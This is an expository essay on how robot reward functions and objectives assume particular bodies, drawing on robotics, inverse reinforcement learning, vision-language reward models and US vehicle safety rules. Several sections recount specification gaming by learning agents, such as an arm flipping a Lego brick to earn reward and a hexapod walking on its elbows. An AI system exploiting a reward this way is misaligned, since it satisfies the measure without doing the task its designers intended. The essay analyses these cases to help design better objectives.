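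The measure thus assumes that volume stands for everything a robot costs, and that a small robot is as useful as a large one for each unit of distance. These assumptions matter only when the volume can vary, because dividing every score by the same volume doesn't change the ranking of controllers. A designer who needs a certain performance could instead set a required distance and minimise the volume. The new cheetah would win if the required distance were 100 units but fail if it were 200.

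### Bodies that depend on their controllers

Two bodies can get similar scores on a sound measure of distance and still differ greatly, because the outer problem evaluates each body only with its best controller. In *Beyond Task Reward*, Zhang (2026) tested two simulated soft robots made of voxels. With trained neural networks that sensed the body at every step, the robots scored 10.58 and 10.60 for walking forward. Zhang then replaced the networks with a simple rhythm that used no sensing. The first robot kept walking and scored 5.93, while the second barely moved and scored 2.12.

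The rhythm set the target length of each muscle-like voxel as a wave passing through the body:

length of voxel i at time t = c + α sin(2πft + p·xᵢ + q·yᵢ + φ)

The voxel's position in the body is (xᵢ, yᵢ). The resting length c and the wave size α stayed fixed, leaving four numbers to choose: the frequency f, the starting phase φ, and p and q, which set how the wave spreads across the body. Zhang tried 48 random settings for each body, repeated the search three times and averaged the best scores.

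An earlier version of the wave used each voxel's number instead of its position. The numbers depend only on the order in which the program lists the voxels, so renumbering the voxels of an unchanged body gave it a different rhythm. Using positions removed this dependence exactly. It also reversed the result for the two walkers. With the number-based wave, the first had scored 1.66 and the second 2.06.

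Across 874 bodies in three tasks, the performance rankings under the two waves were only moderately similar, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order. Whether a body "needs little control" therefore depends on the choice of simple controller as well as on the body, and Zhang recommends reporting the controller with the score.

The ordinary score gives little of this information. On the three tasks, differences in it accounted for 39%, 33% and 10% of the variation in how well bodies did with the position-based wave. Nine measurements of body shape did not predict how well they did either. Another measure of the body's contribution, included in Wang and colleagues' survey, is how much the present state helps predict the next one when the action is already known. But, as Zhang notes, a body can strongly influence what happens next without helping with the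 task.

A designer can use this to choose between bodies that score almost equally. Zhang took ordinary co-design runs, kept the bodies within 5% of the best score and picked the one that did best with the simple wave. In all eight runs that offered a choice, this body was different from the top scorer, and it scored at most 0.10 points lower on ordinary reward. In seven of the eight, it also did better than the top scorer with a third kind of wave, which Zhang had not used to choose it. Building the same preference into the search was less successful. Results improved in three of five runs, short of the target of four that Zhang had set in advance.

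All of this was in simulation, and the ordinary scores were less reliable than they looked. One of the chosen designs scored 9.05 at first but only 2.02 after Zhang retrained its controller for twice as long. The formula for the outer problem assumes that the inner one has been solved, so that each body has its best controller. In practice, training stops when the budget runs out, and some bodies are selected or rejected because of when it stopped.

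## Robot rewards written for named parts and faces

A reward can also fail while the robot's body stays the same. If the robot turns an object over or starts walking on its elbows, the names in the reward still refer to the same parts, but those parts now serve different functions.

### Three rewards for one brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues trained the simulated arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). The arm, which had six joints and three fingers, had 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and put it on another. When only a finished stack earned a reward, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produced one. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for the intermediate steps. At each moment the arm received the largest reward it qualified for.

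| Step | Reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.125 | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside an imaginary box around the first brick |
| Grasp | 0.25 | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table |
| Stack | 1 | The first brick is in the right position relative to the second |

In the version that learned the whole task, the reward also rose smoothly as the arm made progress. Once the brick was in the air, it was

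0.25 + 0.25 (1 − tanh²(wd))

where d is the distance from the brick to its place on the other brick and w is a constant. As d shrinks to zero, this rises to 0.5.

The grasping condition relies on the assumption that the brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it, and it includes nothing about fingers. Flipping the brick earned reward because Popov and colleagues, while designing the reward, calculated it from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face.

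The bottom face of a brick h centimetres tall is at height 0 when the brick is upright on the table and at height h or slightly more when it is upside down. A robot can therefore earn a reward for raising that face by flipping the brick instead of lifting it, just as a toppling pole can earn a reward for jumping if the reward measures the height of a foot. The centre of the brick is a better reference point because it stays at about h/2 either way. But standing the brick on end raises its centre to half its length, so a brick more than 6 cm long could still pass the 3 cm test without leaving the table.

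Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of "stacked", in which the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top face of the blue brick. A flipped red brick fails the first condition, and a red brick held in the air beside the blue one fails the second.

The stacking condition that Popov and colleagues used works differently. It takes a point s₁ near the centre of the first brick and a point s₂ just above the second brick, where s₁ should end up. The bricks count as stacked if

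|C(s₁ − s₂)| < Δ

in each of three directions, where Δ is the allowed error. The matrix C converts the gap between the points into the second brick's own coordinates, so the target moves with that brick if the arm knocks it askew.

The two conditions give different results in some cases. If the second brick lies on its side with the first attached to its studs, the bricks meet Popov and colleagues' condition for a stack but not Krakovna and colleagues', because neither face of the first brick is above the other. If the first brick rests upside down on the second, its centre is nearly in the right place, so it may meet Popov and colleagues' condition, depending on Δ, but it fails Krakovna and colleagues'. A designer has to decide whether the aim is to join two bricks or to build a tower.

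Neither description of a stack mentions the arm, so both would work for a robot with a suction cup. The reaching reward would not, because a suction cup has no fingertips. Popov and colleagues also trained the arm with the stacking reward alone, by starting each attempt from a random point along a successful one. The arm learned to stack within a million steps. The reward no longer mentioned fingertips, but the successful attempts came from a controller that had already learned to stack.

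They report two other surprises unrelated to names. The arm sometimes gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, and sometimes did not release it, because releasing it would have lost the grasping reward before the arm received the stacking reward.

### Walking without feet and grasping without a motor

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from injuries. They first used a search algorithm, MAP-Elites, to collect a variety of gaits in simulation. The algorithm sorted gaits by the fraction of time each leg touched the ground, using the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and kept the fastest gait in each category. Six legs with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 categories, and the algorithm filled about 13,000 of them.

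The team thought the algorithm could not fill the category in which none of the robot's six feet ever touched the ground, but Lehman and colleagues recount that it did. The video showed a robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

This was a valid solution, since the search was for the fastest gait in which no foot touched the ground. The researchers had wrongly assumed that walking requires feet. The program counted only foot contact when it assigned gaits to categories. An elbow is part of a leg, so counting contact anywhere on the leg would have put the same gait in a different category.

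Cully and colleagues used the robot's feet only to sort its gaits. The score was how far the robot moved in a chosen direction in five seconds, which was still a sensible measure after it lost a leg. With one leg missing, a standard hand-designed gait moved the robot at about 0.04 metres per second, while the gaits it found by trying entries from its collection reached a median of 0.21. They got similar results when they instead sorted gaits by how the torso tilted and turned, or by six measures picked at random from a list of 63.

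Measuring distance on the real robot did assume something about its body, though. The robot estimated its movement with a camera fixed on top. Some kinds of damage made it flip over, and the software then reported that it had travelled several metres forward or backward. Cully and colleagues therefore set any distance below zero or above two metres to zero. A robot walking on its elbows would have had its camera underneath, so a gait that worked might have scored zero.

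Lehman and colleagues also describe a robot arm that Ecarlat's team used to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, the team disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, MAP-Elites found a movement in which the arm pulled the box towards its base, then swept the gripper across the table so fast that the box forced the fingers open and lodged between them. The arm could then carry the box to many more places.

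The objective counted only where the box went, so this too was a valid solution. Disabling the gripper had stopped the robot from moving its fingers, but the fingers could still hold things. In an older case, a bug had turned off a robot arm's main motor. The arm reached distant targets by slowly turning its elbow away and whipping it back, which swung the whole arm round. The researchers noticed the bug only because evolution was taking five times as long as before.

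### The terms of a walking reward

Rewards for real legged robots have many more terms than a reward based only on distance. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) gives a typical example with 18 terms. Two terms reward the robot for matching the speed and turning rate that an operator commands. The other 16 are penalties, whose weights grow from zero to the values below during training.

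| What the term scores | Weight | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | 2.0 | An outcome |
| Matching the commanded rate of turning | 1.0 | An outcome |
| Vertical speed | 2.0 | Trunk |
| Speed of pitching and rolling | 0.05 | Trunk |
| Angle of pitch and roll | 5.0 | Trunk |
| Distance from normal walking height | 30 | Trunk |
| Distance of joints from a standing pose | 14.4 | Joints |
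| Joints near their position limits | 120 | Joints |
| Joints near their speed limits | 10 | Joints |
| Joint acceleration | 0.000005 | Joints |
| Joint torque | 0.00024 | Joints |
| Change in commands to the joints | 0.12 | Joints |
| Jerkiness of those commands | 0.12 | Joints |
| Time each foot spends in the air | 0.1 | Feet |
| Left and right feet both in the air | 0.5 | Feet |
| Sideways distance between feet | 2.0 | Feet |
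| Force on the feet | 0.008 | Feet |
| Parts of the robot hitting each other | 1.0 | Any two parts |

Only two terms specify an outcome, and even those measure movement relative to the trunk. The speed term is 2 exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the error in metres per second, so a robot off by half a metre per second gets 0.74 points instead of 2.

Like the Hopper's angle limits, the penalty on pitch and roll assumes that the robot has a right way up. A robot on its back has rolled by π radians, so it loses 5π², or about 49 points, at full weight. Following commands perfectly earns only 3 points, so this reward would rule out elbow walking.

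The height penalty is 30 times the squared difference, in metres, between the trunk's height and its normal height. Because each robot is compared with its own normal height, a small robot doesn't count as fallen when it is standing. But the difference isn't scaled to the robot's size, so a robot that sags by 10 cm loses 0.3 points whether it normally stands 30 cm or a metre tall, although the smaller one has lost a third of its height.

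As printed, the air-time formula deducts points when a foot lands after more than half a second in the air and adds them when it lands sooner. The next term penalises having both feet of a left-right pair off the ground, so a robot that hopped on both feet would lose points with every hop, however well it followed commands.

Many walking rewards also penalise contact with the thighs. This one doesn't, but *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) has a broader version, which deducts 2 points for each non-foot part that touches something with more than one newton of force. A single knee on the ground therefore cancels the full reward for matching the commanded speed. The penalty makes sense if the robot has stumbled, but not if it is using its knee to climb onto a ledge.

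Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024) say in *One Policy to Run Them All* that penalties like these are not essential for learning to walk and only shape the gait. Most of the assumptions about bodies are therefore in reward terms that a designer could drop, though the robot might then jitter, stamp or wear out its motors.

### One controller for many robots

Bohlinger and colleagues trained a single controller for 16 robots, including nine with four legs, five humanoids and one with six legs. All the robots share 14 reward terms, nearly all of which are in the table above. Seven of the terms have the same weight for every robot, including those for walking height, air time and left-right symmetry.

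They retuned the other seven, which mostly concern joints, effort and following commands. For example, the weight on torque is 0.0004 for the 3 kg OP3 and 0.00002 for Talos, a 93 kg humanoid whose joints need far larger torques. Each robot also has its own normal height, standing pose and joint limits, so these settings supply much of the information about the body that the shared terms need.

Retuning the reward weights for each robot was mostly unnecessary. Bohlinger and colleagues trained a controller with one set of weights for all 16 robots, with high rewards for following commands and low penalties, and it did only slightly worse on the individually tuned rewards.

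The same weights can still treat robots differently. The tallest robot, at 1.77 metres, is almost 15 times as tall as the smallest, at 12 cm. A pendulum's swing time grows with the square root of its length, so if the robots' legs are in proportion to their heights and swing like pendulums, the tall robot's steps naturally take almost four times as long. The air-time term still compares both robots with the same half second.

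*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* extends the approach to 1,012 computer-generated bodies with two, four or six legs. The researchers trained a separate controller for each training body, then trained one network to imitate all the controllers. The same reward weights worked for every body, but the researchers changed four for the humanoids to improve their gait style.

This reward also averages over joints and feet, but scores still aren't comparable between kinds of robot, because humanoids put more force on each foot. If a two-legged and a six-legged robot of equal weight stand still with their weight evenly spread, each foot of the two-legged robot bears three times as much force. The penalty squares the force, so the two-legged robot's average penalty is nine times as large.

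One remedy is to express quantities as percentages of each robot's normal values. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025) does this for its training settings, including limits and penalties, and uses the same reward coefficients for 50 robots.

The controllers rely less on named body parts than the rewards do. A simple way to feed data from different robots into one network is to give each joint a numbered slot and fill the unused slots with zeros, but then the same slot may hold a knee on one robot and a hip on another. Bohlinger and colleagues found that this worked noticeably worse than describing each joint by properties such as its position, axis and torque limit. Their controller relied heavily on these descriptions. When they shuffled the descriptions, a four-legged robot could stand but fell after a step or two, and a humanoid could not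 stand. The controller in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) also receives descriptions of the joints, along with the mass of the trunk.

A new robot can have a joint arrangement that is new to the controller, but someone still has to specify for the reward which parts are feet, which feet form a pair and what standing looks like.

### How few parts robots have in common

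Those questions have answers for most walking robots, but many robots don't walk. Ringe, Nolte and colleagues (2025) catalogued the visible features of 222 robots from an online guide in *METAMORPH*. They built their vocabulary from 111 of these robots, in which they found 133 features. A feature appeared in about 7.6 robots on average, and 69 features appeared just once.

A few features were much more common. Of the 111 robots, Ringe and colleagues recorded a body in 91, a head in 74, an arm in 60 and a leg in 44. A reward that refers to legs would therefore have nothing to measure on 67 of the robots, and even one that refers to a body would fail on 20.

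They also compared three robots by dividing the number of features each pair shares by the number that either has. The wheeled delivery robot Starship and the small humanoid Nao scored 0 because they share no features. The four-legged robot Spot scored 0.125 with Starship and only 0.07 with Nao, although Spot and Nao both walk.

These figures probably overstate how much robots differ for the purposes of a reward. The comparison treats two eyes with different descriptions as no more alike than an eye and a leg. Ringe and colleagues also later merged many of the rare features, for instance by grouping different tools together. But Starship has no legs, however the features are grouped, so an objective for both Starship and Nao would have to specify an outcome, such as a parcel at the right door, or use a reward model trained on video to recognize success.

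Parts with the same name can differ in position and function from one robot to another. When Ringe and colleagues proposed grouping parts by their usual position, with feet at the bottom, roboticists objected that a flying or underwater robot might have its feet on top. The survey covers only appearance, and it notes that a part shaped like a hand may be unable to grasp anything. A reward for "closing the hand" would run without an error on such a robot, and the robot could earn the reward without ever picking anything up.

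## Carrying an objective from one body to another

Suppose a person lifts a tray with two hands and a one-armed robot has to do the same. The robot could copy the angle of the elbows, the upward push, or the result, a level tray at chest height. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, call the general difficulty the correspondence problem. An imitator with a different body has to find actions that take it through a series of subgoals corresponding to the demonstrator's.

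Subgoals can correspond by state, action or effect. Matching states, which for a body include its posture, requires the imitator to have similar parts. Matching actions requires motors that can make a similar movement. Matching effects requires only that both agents can change the same things in the world, so it makes the fewest assumptions about the body.

An objective that specifies only the result gives the imitator the most freedom. Alissandrakis and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to paint walls from a human painter. It could repeat the painter's brush strokes, or it could throw a bucket of paint at the wall. Their suggested measure of success therefore includes both a covered wall and the absence of stains on the windows and carpet. If the robot copied the brush strokes, it would avoid the stains without a separate requirement.

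### Chess pieces that copy a Queen

To study the problem in a simple setting, Alissandrakis and colleagues treated chess pieces as agents with different bodies. A Queen moved at random over an empty board, and another piece tried to reach each square where the Queen had stopped. The imitator always made the single move that brought it closest to its target, and gave up on that target when no single move would bring it closer.

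"Closest" needs a measure of distance. If the target is x squares across and y squares up, the three they tried were

sum: |x| + |y|

straight line: √(x² + y²)

larger: max(|x|, |y|)

Suppose the Queen moves three squares diagonally and a Rook has to copy it. By the first measure, the Rook starts 6 away from the Queen's final square. Moving three squares across reduces the distance to 3, and moving three squares up reduces it to 0. By the last measure, the Rook starts 3 away, and moving across leaves the distance at 3 because the Rook is still three squares too low. No single move reduces the distance, so the Rook stays where it is.

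A Bishop copying a move of three squares to the east has the opposite problem. It cannot land on the target, which is the wrong colour, but it can reach a square next to it. However, when distance is measured as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances to the target, no diagonal move from its starting square brings the Bishop closer.

| Queen's move | Imitator | Sum | Straight line | Larger |
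|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three squares diagonally | Rook | Arrives | Arrives | Never moves |
| Three squares east | Bishop | Never moves | Stops one square away | Stops one square away |

All three measures compare effects, and none refers to how a piece moves, yet two of them suit one body and leave another unable to move. This is partly because the agent looks only one move ahead. Alissandrakis and colleagues found that, over long walks, the choice of measure changed the character of the imitation but made no significant difference to the overall scores.

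A better measure was not enough for the Knight, because some of its routes include a move away from the target. To end up three squares east, for example, it can hop twice to the north-east, overshooting on the second hop, and then hop back. The ALICE system kept a library of move sequences from the Knight's own history that happened to produce the right displacement. With the library, the Knight eventually reached nearly all of the Queen's stops, compared with fewer than 20% without it. The library did not help the Bishop, which can never visit half the board.

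*Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, a later paper by the same group (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues), describes a system that turns recordings of human demonstrations into actions for different robots, again with a choice of measures for the effects.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

In these studies a person chose what to match. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer this from demonstrations, by finding a reward that would make the demonstrator's behaviour the best available. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Some differ only in their shaping terms, which reward approaching certain states and penalise leaving them. These terms don't change what is best for the original body to do, but they can make the reward wrong for a different body.

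In an example from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), an agent has two buttons. Button a takes it to room A and button b to room B, and after each visit it returns to the start. The true reward is +1 for each visit to A and −1 for each visit to B, so the agent always presses a. A reward of +1 for pressing a and −1 for pressing b explains this behaviour equally well.

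If the wires are swapped so that a leads to B, an agent with the true reward learns to press b, while an agent with the other reward keeps pressing a and visits B forever. Changing a robot's body can have the same effect, because a familiar motor command now leads somewhere else. Fu and colleagues use "dynamics" to mean the way actions change the state, and they want a reward that still works when the dynamics change.

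Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, repeats four steps:

1. A learner acts in the original environment and records its states and actions.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's steps from the expert's.
3. The discriminator's output becomes a reward, which is higher for steps that look like the expert's.
4. The learner trains on this reward.

The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert:

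D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, which is already known, so only f has to be learned. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). If exp(f) is 0.6 and the learner takes the action 20% of the time, D is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.1. The reward falls as the learner takes the action more often, reaching zero at 60%.

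Training ideally ends when the discriminator does no better than chance, so that D is ½ everywhere. At that point exp(f) equals the expert's probability of taking each action. This f is a poor reward for a new body because, like the reward for pressing a, it favours whatever the expert did.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ, a number just below 1, discounts the future. The first part, g, depends only on the current state. The other two terms absorb the shaping. Under the right conditions, g becomes the true reward plus a constant, and h becomes the value of each state, meaning the total reward the expert can expect from there onwards.

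The value of a state depends on the agent's body. For example, a spot two metres from the goal is worth less to an agent that can barely crawl than to one that moves easily. The true reward for reaching the goal can still be the same for both, so a designer can discard the value term h and train the new body on the reward term g alone.

### The ant with two disabled legs

To test this, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant that ran forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new controller with the same reward. The table gives average scores over five runs.

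| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| State-only reward from the new method | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
| Reward on states and actions from the earlier method | −44.8 |
| Controller copied from the intact ant | −58.8 |
| True reward, for comparison | 315.5 |

Only the ants trained on the first reward or the true reward made progress. The intact ant had run sideways, but with the learned reward, the disabled ant turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

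The copied controller is the most informative baseline, because it was nearly optimal on the intact ant and failed only when the body changed. The earlier method had done badly even on the intact ant, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer. Agents trained on the learned reward still scored only 41% of what agents trained on the true reward did.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the body stays the same. On the Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, while a version that could also use actions scored 1,840. This is probably because such tasks usually penalize effort, and a function of state alone may be unable to express that penalty.

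The change of body was also limited. The learned g takes the ant's state as its input, and shrinking a leg doesn't change the number of joint angles in that state. A six-legged ant would have more joint angles than g can take as input. The test therefore covers only a change in how the body's existing parts respond.

### When a reward can be recovered

The guarantee for g requires that the true reward depends only on the state, that each action has a predictable result, and that training reaches its ideal end point with demonstrations from an optimal expert. Conversely, Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

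The last condition is that every state must be linked to every other. Two states are "linked" if the expert can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

A Knight shows why this matters, because every move takes it to a square of the opposite colour. No square leads to both a black and a white square, so the two colours are never linked. With γ at 0.9, we can take any true reward for the Knight, add 9 points for each black square and subtract 10 for each white one, without changing its best route. Because the Knight has to alternate colours, the discounted total of these changes depends only on where it started. No amount of watching the Knight could therefore rule out the altered reward.

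A Queen trained on the altered reward could collect 9 extra points a turn by staying on black squares. The reward therefore fails for the Queen, even though it depends only on the state and perfectly explains the Knight's behavior. The condition would hold if the Knight could stay put. Demonstrations from a Queen would also solve the problem in this case, because they would show no preference for black squares. Demonstrations from several bodies can thus rule out rewards that demonstrations from one body cannot.

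*oIRL* (2020) still describes rewards learned from demonstrations as generally entangled with the dynamics. It extends the method to actions that last for several steps and reports rewards that carried over in complex transfer tasks.

### Learning progress from several bodies

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses several bodies from the start, and pictures instead of a list of joint angles. It learns from videos of different agents doing the same task, without any record of their actions or labels for which body is which.

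A network φ turns each video frame into a short list of numbers. To train it, the program takes a frame from one video and finds its closest match in another, using a weighted average of the other video's frames. It then finds the closest match to that average in the first video. If it started at frame 30 and returns to frame 34, the penalty is (34 − 30)² = 16. The penalty shrinks when frames at the same stage of the task get similar numbers, even if they show different agents.

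The reward is then a distance to the goal:

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − z‖² / κ

where z is the average of φ over the last frames of all the videos, and κ sets the scale. An agent earns more as its camera image comes to resemble, in these numbers, a finished task.

The main test took place in a flat simulated world, where an agent pushed three blocks into a zone. It used 1,000 demonstrations for each of four bodies: three sticks of different lengths and a round body with two gripping arms. The longest stick could sweep up all the blocks at once and took 48 time steps on average, while the gripper took 111.

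Zakka and colleagues held out each of four bodies in turn, learned a reward from the other three, and used it to train an agent with the held-out body. The agent learned faster than it did with other kinds of learned reward, and at least as fast as with the true reward. The true reward counted only blocks inside the zone, whereas the learned one also rose as a block approached the zone, so matching or beating the true reward's speed doesn't mean that the learned reward defined the task better.

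The method still assumes that different bodies pass through matching stages. A gripper may reach a stage where it has delivered one block and two remain outside, but a long stick can skip that stage. The method also assumes that every video ends in success, because it defines the goal as an average of the videos' final frames. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) addresses the case where some demonstrations fail.

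Zakka and colleagues also filmed people moving five pens into one cup and then another with nine kinds of "hand", including tweezers, ski gloves and a lobster costume. The task took about 11 seconds with a bare hand and 38 with a pair of clamps. When someone left the pens in the first cup, the learned reward was about half the reward for finishing the task. This was encouraging, but all nine hands were in the training videos and no robot learned from the reward.

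### Reward models for any robot

XIRL needs a new set of videos for each task. A vision-language reward model takes a video and a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and scores how well the robot did. No one has to specify which parts are feet or retune the weights for each robot. The feature map is inside a large neural network, so its assumptions come from the videos and labels used in training.

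In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. Each model scored the outcome of each example from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The model they trained for this task was off by 0.67 points on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini by 0.69, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had been trained on robot data, by 0.91.

Every robot in the test also appeared in the training data for the paper's own model, so the test gave that model new instructions but no new bodies. Its accuracy still varied widely. With a single xArm, a make of robot arm, the average error was 0.10 points on one collection of videos and 0.95 on another. With two xArms handling a towel, it was 1.39. The gap between the single-arm collections suggests that tasks, scenes and cameras matter a great deal, so the second arm may not explain the worst result.

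Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real arm on two tasks, with 20 trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward model | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

Some of Gemini's errors were basic. It gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 when the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the arm was holding the monkey above a towel instead of putting it down.

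In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) did test unfamiliar robots. They trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, plus videos of people. They then tested it on 976 recordings of six bodies, including a human hand. Three of the six were absent from the training data.

They compared their model with several others, including the RoboReward model and the method in *TOPReward* (2026), which prompts a general model to judge whether the robot completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. The first column below shows how steadily the score rises during successful attempts, and the second shows how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. A value of 1 is perfect in both columns.

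| Model | Rise during success | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 mini, given shuffled frames | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.64 means the model puts 82% of pairs in the right order. The first column is a weak test because it compares scores with elapsed time, so a model that only tracked time would get a perfect 1. When Liang and colleagues trained their model only to predict progress, it still got 0.93 in the first column, but its ranking score fell to 0.31. Comparisons between attempts, including failed ones, made most of the difference.

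*TOPReward* itself reports that the method tracks progress well on 130 real tasks across several kinds of robot arm. The two results may differ because of the videos or the underlying model, but a good result on one collection does not guarantee a good result on another.

The scores in the table pool familiar and unfamiliar bodies, so they can't show how much worse the scores are on unfamiliar ones. The SO-101, a small arm absent from Robometer's training data, provides more direct evidence. Liang and colleagues trained the arm on a mixture of good and poor demonstrations of two tasks. With Robometer's rewards, its success rate averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative.

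On a familiar type of arm, training with Robometer raised success on a simple task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% with RoboReward, which often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. Robometer was less effective at detecting failures in towel folding, where it only matched a simple method based on the controller's uncertainty.

*D&A* (November 2026) attributes errors like Gemini's to a bias towards assuming success. To correct this, it has a model describe the scene first and then score the description against explicit criteria. It reports that this method matches or beats specially trained reward models, with no extra training.

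The order alone may not be enough, though. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the video of the closed drawer, without mentioning the task, it described the gripper closing on the handle and pulling, so a score based on that description would still have been wrong.

### What the videos and labels take for granted

RoboReward's labels follow written rules, so several of their assumptions are unusually easy to find. For example, the rules define "left" and "right" from the point of view of the robot's base or, if the base is out of sight, from the camera's. If the camera faces the robot, a cup on the robot's left is on the camera's right. Moving the camera slightly, so that the base is out of sight, can therefore change the label for the same behavior from success to failure.

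The rules also reject any example that doesn't show the details needed to judge success. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it leaves out tasks such as tightening a screw or warming a pan, where success and failure may look the same. A robot with touch sensors might detect that the screw was loose, but a reward model that receives only video would not.

Other rules define which object names are interchangeable. "Towel", "cloth", "napkin" and "rag" can all name the same destination if the colour and position match, but a "sandwich slice" is not a "toy cheese". A kitchen robot might need to distinguish a napkin from a rag, and labels made under these rules would not teach a model the difference. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines cases in which paraphrasing the whole instruction changes the reward for the same recorded behaviour.

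Most of RoboReward's tasks are also short. *HELP* (2026) notes that existing tests could better evaluate long tasks, where a model has to follow progress through many stages.

Finally, the labels measure only how well the end state matches the instruction. A robot that knocks over a glass while opening the drawer can still score 5 out of 5, because the instruction didn't mention the glass. Likewise, if the painting robot is told only to cover the wall, its score would not reflect any damage to the carpet.

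## Vehicle safety rules that assumed a driver's hands and feet

US vehicle safety standards, which are objectives with only two scores, pass and fail, also assume a human driver's body. RoboReward's labelling rules can be revised at any time, but changing a safety standard requires a public process that can last for years. The published records of this process give officials' reasons, often clause by clause, for keeping, reinterpreting or replacing the old wording.

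The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards but does not approve cars. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the agency enforces the standards by testing, so it can do little to enforce a clause that has no test.

In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how the standards applied to a car it was developing with no steering wheel or pedals. Software would always drive the car. Google worried that if passengers had controls, they might override the software and make the car less safe. NHTSA's reply, *Google -- compiled response to 12 Nov 15 interp request* (2016), covers dozens of clauses.

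### What the agency could reread

Federal regulations define a driver as the person in the vehicle sitting "immediately behind the steering control system". Google suggested three ways to apply this definition to a car that nobody on board could steer. The term could have no meaning for such a car, so clauses mentioning a driver would not apply. It could refer to the software. For some clauses, the driver's position could mean the left front seat, even though the person sitting there could not control the car.

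NHTSA treated the software as the driver, reasoning that the driver should be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". The written definition identifies the driver partly by a seat, while the new reading defined the driver only by role. But the agency held that an interpretation may clarify a term but may not contradict plain language, so a new reading of "driver" was not enough if a clause mentioned a hand or a foot.

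| Clause | Requirement | Answer for Google's car |
|---|---|---|
| No. 135, S5.3.1 | A foot control works the main brakes | Fails, because the software has no feet |
| No. 108, S9.4 | The driver can switch headlamp beams with a simple movement of a hand or foot | The plain wording still applies |
| No. 126, S7 | Testers measure the steering wheel's angle | Google cannot certify a car with no wheel |
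| No. 114, S5.3 | The brake must be "depressed" before the car leaves "park" | Software could do this, but the agency needs more information and a test |
| No. 111 | The driver gets a view behind the car | The software may receive it, but no test exists |
| No. 135, S5.1.2 | Either a warning tells the driver that the brakes are worn, or someone can check them by eye from outside | Google can use the second option |

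The term "foot control" specifies that a foot does the pressing, while "depressed" allows anything to do it. The brake-wear clause caused no trouble because one of its two options did not mention a driver.

The wording of the turn-signal rule limited how far NHTSA could accommodate Google's car. Clause S9.1.1 of Standard No. 108 requires the signal to cancel itself when the steering wheel turns, and also to have a manual control that cancels it. Google's car cancelled the signal according to the position of the steering rack, the part that a steering wheel would normally turn. NHTSA agreed that it would have intended this if cars without steering wheels had existed when it wrote the standard. The car still failed to meet the clause because it had no manual control.

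Reading "driver" to mean the software also had side effects. Standard No. 126 requires a warning light in clear view of the driver when the stability control system malfunctions. An electronic signal to the software might satisfy that clause without informing the passengers. The seat belt warning for the driver's seat has a similar problem, since software needs no belt. These warnings protected a person who both controlled the car and rode in it, but the new reading separated those roles. NHTSA recommended that Google warn passengers whenever any occupied seat had an unfastened belt, and make the malfunction light visible from at least one seat so that worried passengers could decide not to ride.

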